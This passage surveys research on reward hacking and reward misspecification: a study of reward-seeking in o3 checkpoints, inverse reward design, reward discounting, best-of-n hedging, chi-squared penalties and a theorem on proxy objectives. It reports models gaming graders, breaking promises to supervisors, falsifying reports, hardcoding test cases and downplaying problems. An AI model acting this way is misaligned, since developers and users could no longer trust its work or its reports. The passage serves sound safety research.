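*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the grader's preferences over the developers' intentions. Ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because both kinds of model act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts.

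The experiment used two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs when the grader likes them, and the second uses them in 30% when the leadership likes them, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to give the two parties opposite preferences because a model that read about only one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it.

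The researchers applied this to four *checkpoints*, copies saved at successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, using three matters of coding style and 14 tests. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

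A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on tests. For one of these, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

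Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, not the method. Even if they are wrong, a constant lean wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often released models break promises. Released models do show related behaviour, though. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current systems routinely hardcode test cases and downplay problems to score well.

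This is a different failure from Alice's. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would only run the unit tests, then made the promise and broke it. Inverse reward design gives an estimate of people's wishes to a planner already designed to fulfil them. This model had the right information about its developers' wishes but did not act on it, so a better estimate would not have helped.

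### A distribution over reward models

The method closest to the inference step keeps many possible reward functions instead of one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, took a language model that training had made less toxic and paired its answers with those of the original model. They treated each pair as a noisily rational choice of the less toxic answer:

P(trained answer preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α w · Δφ))

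Here Δφ is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers, w is a list of weights on the embedding, and α has the same role as β. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. The researchers added the data in several rounds, using each posterior as the next prior, to track how the uncertainty shrank. They could detect prompts unlike the training data because different plausible weights gave different results on them.

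They then retrained the original model with the average weights as the reward. Toxicity fell about as much as it had with the reward that produced the trained model. But averaging discards the disagreement among the weights, as it did for the robot that crossed the lava.

Bou and colleagues infer the objective that training rewarded, which in their main experiment was a toxicity classifier's score. If the classifier had wrongly penalised a harmless dialect, the trained model would have avoided that dialect, and the inferred objective would have included avoiding it. The model's outputs alone can't be used to separate the designer's intention from the classifier's mistakes, because the model learned both from the classifier.

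### Discounting and hedging

A developer can trust the existing reward less instead of inferring a better one. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a learning agent that gives less weight to the reward for an action when the people who rate that action disagree. It also does so when several networks disagree about how much reward the action will eventually bring, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations.

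On small grids, this method reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other learning methods. Singha also tested it on simulated walking robots and with 10% to 30% noise added to the ratings, and found few safety violations. All three raters were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well disagreement among real people indicates where a reward is wrong.

Singha says that the method doesn't try to recover the true reward. It limits optimisation and assumes that a reward is more likely to be badly wrong where the estimates are uncertain. This assumption fails when all the raters make the same mistake. If they are all impressed by a confident but false answer, their ratings agree, and the agent has no reason to discount that answer.

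Hedging applies a similar idea after training, when a system generates several answers and returns one. In *best-of-n* selection, it returns whichever of n answers the reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. The more answers a system generates, the more likely the top one ranks first because of an error in its score.

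Suppose a reward model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and match the true value of each answer, except that the 5% of answers it scores highest are worthless. A random answer is worth 0.45 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raises the average to 0.62, the most that any number of answers can give. The average falls to 0.52 with ten answers and 0.07 with 50, because a set of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one worthless answer, which is then chosen.

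Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of selection methods, as selection gets stronger the average true reward either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, their HedgeTune algorithm finds the single best setting. HedgeTune can choose n, the number of candidate answers, or keep n fixed and choose λ in a rule that picks each answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A low λ makes the choice nearly random, while a high λ almost always picks the answer with the top score.

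In a controlled test with 60,000 answers, the researchers made the proxy reward run opposite to the true reward for the 5% of answers that the proxy scored highest. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned random choice earned 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and treated a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward. Where reward hacking appeared, the right setting for the random choice avoided the decline in true reward.

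However, HedgeTune needs true-reward scores for a sample of answers. A developer can get approximate scores from a more expensive judge, and doing this once is reasonable. But the method only determines how strongly to optimize an existing proxy. If the proxy always disagrees with the true reward, the best it can do is ignore the score and return a random answer.

### Staying near trusted behaviour

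Laidlaw and colleagues turn their definition of a proxy, which relies on its correlation with the true reward under some base behaviour, into a method for preventing reward hacking. The machine maximises the proxy but pays a penalty for departing from the base behaviour. If r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base behaviour, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

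The quantity χ² measures how far the situations and actions that the new policy produces differ from those of the base policy. Suppose r = 0.6. A policy that gains 1 on the proxy with χ² = 1 gains at least 0.33 in true reward. For a policy that gains 1.5 with χ² = 4, the lower bound on the gain in true reward is −0.17, so it may do worse than the base policy. If the base policy never crosses lava, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, and the penalty keeps the robot off the lava without any inference about Alice.

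Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, the *KL penalty*, on changes in how likely the model is to give each response. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to it. The first is to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The second is to use χ² instead of KL, which penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy more heavily. If a policy spends half its time on something the base did 1% of the time, KL is 1.6 and χ² is 24. If the base did it 0.01% of the time, KL rises only to 3.9, while χ² rises to 2,499.

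The table gives the true reward in their five tests, where higher is better. The "χ² penalty" column shows results with both changes, except for the chatbot, where comparing situations makes no difference because it gives each answer in one step.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
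| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every test, optimising the proxy alone was disastrous, while optimising it with the χ² penalty did better than the base policy. However, the penalty results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A developer would have to estimate that strength, although the χ² penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

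This method limits optimisation too. It needs no model of the designer, which is an advantage because such models easily go wrong, but it needs a base policy worth staying close to. The pandemic results show the drawback of staying close. The penalised policy improved only slightly on the base policy, while a policy trained on the true reward did far better. If the base policy always walks past pots of gold, the penalty makes the new policy do the same.

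### How much would a designer have to say?

Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy argue that such limits are unavoidable for a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed goal. The main theorem of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns a reward that depends only on outcomes, where an outcome can be the whole future course of events. The theorem has four assumptions.

1. The agent knows what its actions lead to and maximises a proxy that the designer fixed beforehand.
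2. Apart from its connection to the true reward, the proxy contains no information about the environment.
3. Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are.
4. The value of one outcome is no guide to the value of another.

In the simplest case, every outcome is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. Let b be the share of outcomes that are good, p the chance that any given outcome is attainable, and a the average true reward below which the result counts as a catastrophe. To reach a, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

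(1/p) × [a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))]

If 1% of outcomes are good and a = 0.5, the bracket is 2.33 bits. That is very little, but the designer has to speak before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable, so in effect she must supply a list long enough to include one that is. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the total is 2.3 million bits. A single comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, and the largest training set in the experiments of Khalaf and colleagues had 80,000 comparisons. (In the general theorem, b is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation.)

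"Catastrophe" here means an outcome worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance could produce. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a highly capable robot with the wrong goal changes the world to achieve that goal.

The fourth assumption is the least realistic, since someone who hates lava on one map will hate it on the next. If Alice's true reward is a weighted sum of three features, with 20 possible values for each weight, she can specify it completely in 13 bits. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that the grouping would make much difference only if the groups were implausibly easy to reach. Their argument relies on another extreme case, where either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. So the theorem gives a clear reason for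 concern about goals as complex as "run this company's software well", but nobody has measured p or b for such a goal.

The proof also covers a robot that infers a posterior over true rewards from a proxy and plans with the posterior's average. That average is a fixed reward over outcomes, and the second assumption can still hold in a test environment the designer never foresaw. A lemma in the proof shows that replacing a proxy with the average true reward it implies never makes the expected result worse. Inference therefore makes the best use of the bits the designer supplied, but it can't add more.

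The lemma also applies to worst-case planning, because the lowest score an outcome gets under any candidate reward is itself a fixed reward. Some rules compare risky plans by their average score under each candidate. These rules don't reduce to a single reward, but the lemma's reasoning extends to them. If knowing which outcomes are attainable gives the robot no information about which are good, no rule for choosing among attainable outcomes can do better in expectation than choosing by the posterior average.

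A cautious robot can avoid the theorem's conclusion through its fallback action. If doing nothing turns out well 60% of the time and pursuing an arbitrary outcome turns out well 1% of the time, a robot that does nothing whenever its candidates disagree stays above the threshold of 0.5. This works because the robot relies on knowing that a particular action, standing still, is usually harmless, while the theorem's agent considers only outcomes. Somebody has to give the robot that knowledge, as with the choice of reference point in Lavaland.

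Asking the person further questions is more promising, because the first two assumptions then no longer hold. A robot that already knows which outcomes it can bring about only has to ask about those. In the example, it would find a good one after about 100 yes-or-no answers on average, instead of needing 2.3 million bits in advance. Marklund and colleagues regard later feedback and questions as a possible remedy but leave open when they would work. The robot would have to describe each outcome honestly and completely, and the person would have to recognise a bad one from the description. A model that has learned to please its grader may not give such descriptions.

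They also prove that, under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some moderate amount of optimisation that give a better result than acting in ignorance. This supports limiting optimisation, as hedging and the approach of Laidlaw and colleagues do, though the proof doesn't specify how much optimisation is moderate.

### Use in practice

There is no public record of a deployed system that uses inverse reward design. Companies that train language models on human feedback commonly use a reward model with a KL penalty, and train their assistants to interpret requests sensibly without an explicit posterior. This practice is closest to staying near trusted behaviour among the methods above. It also differs from the theorem's setting, since developers often stop training early and release a model that no longer learns. Such a model isn't explicitly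 maximising any reward when people use it, but it may still act as if it were, a possibility that Marklund and colleagues leave to later work.
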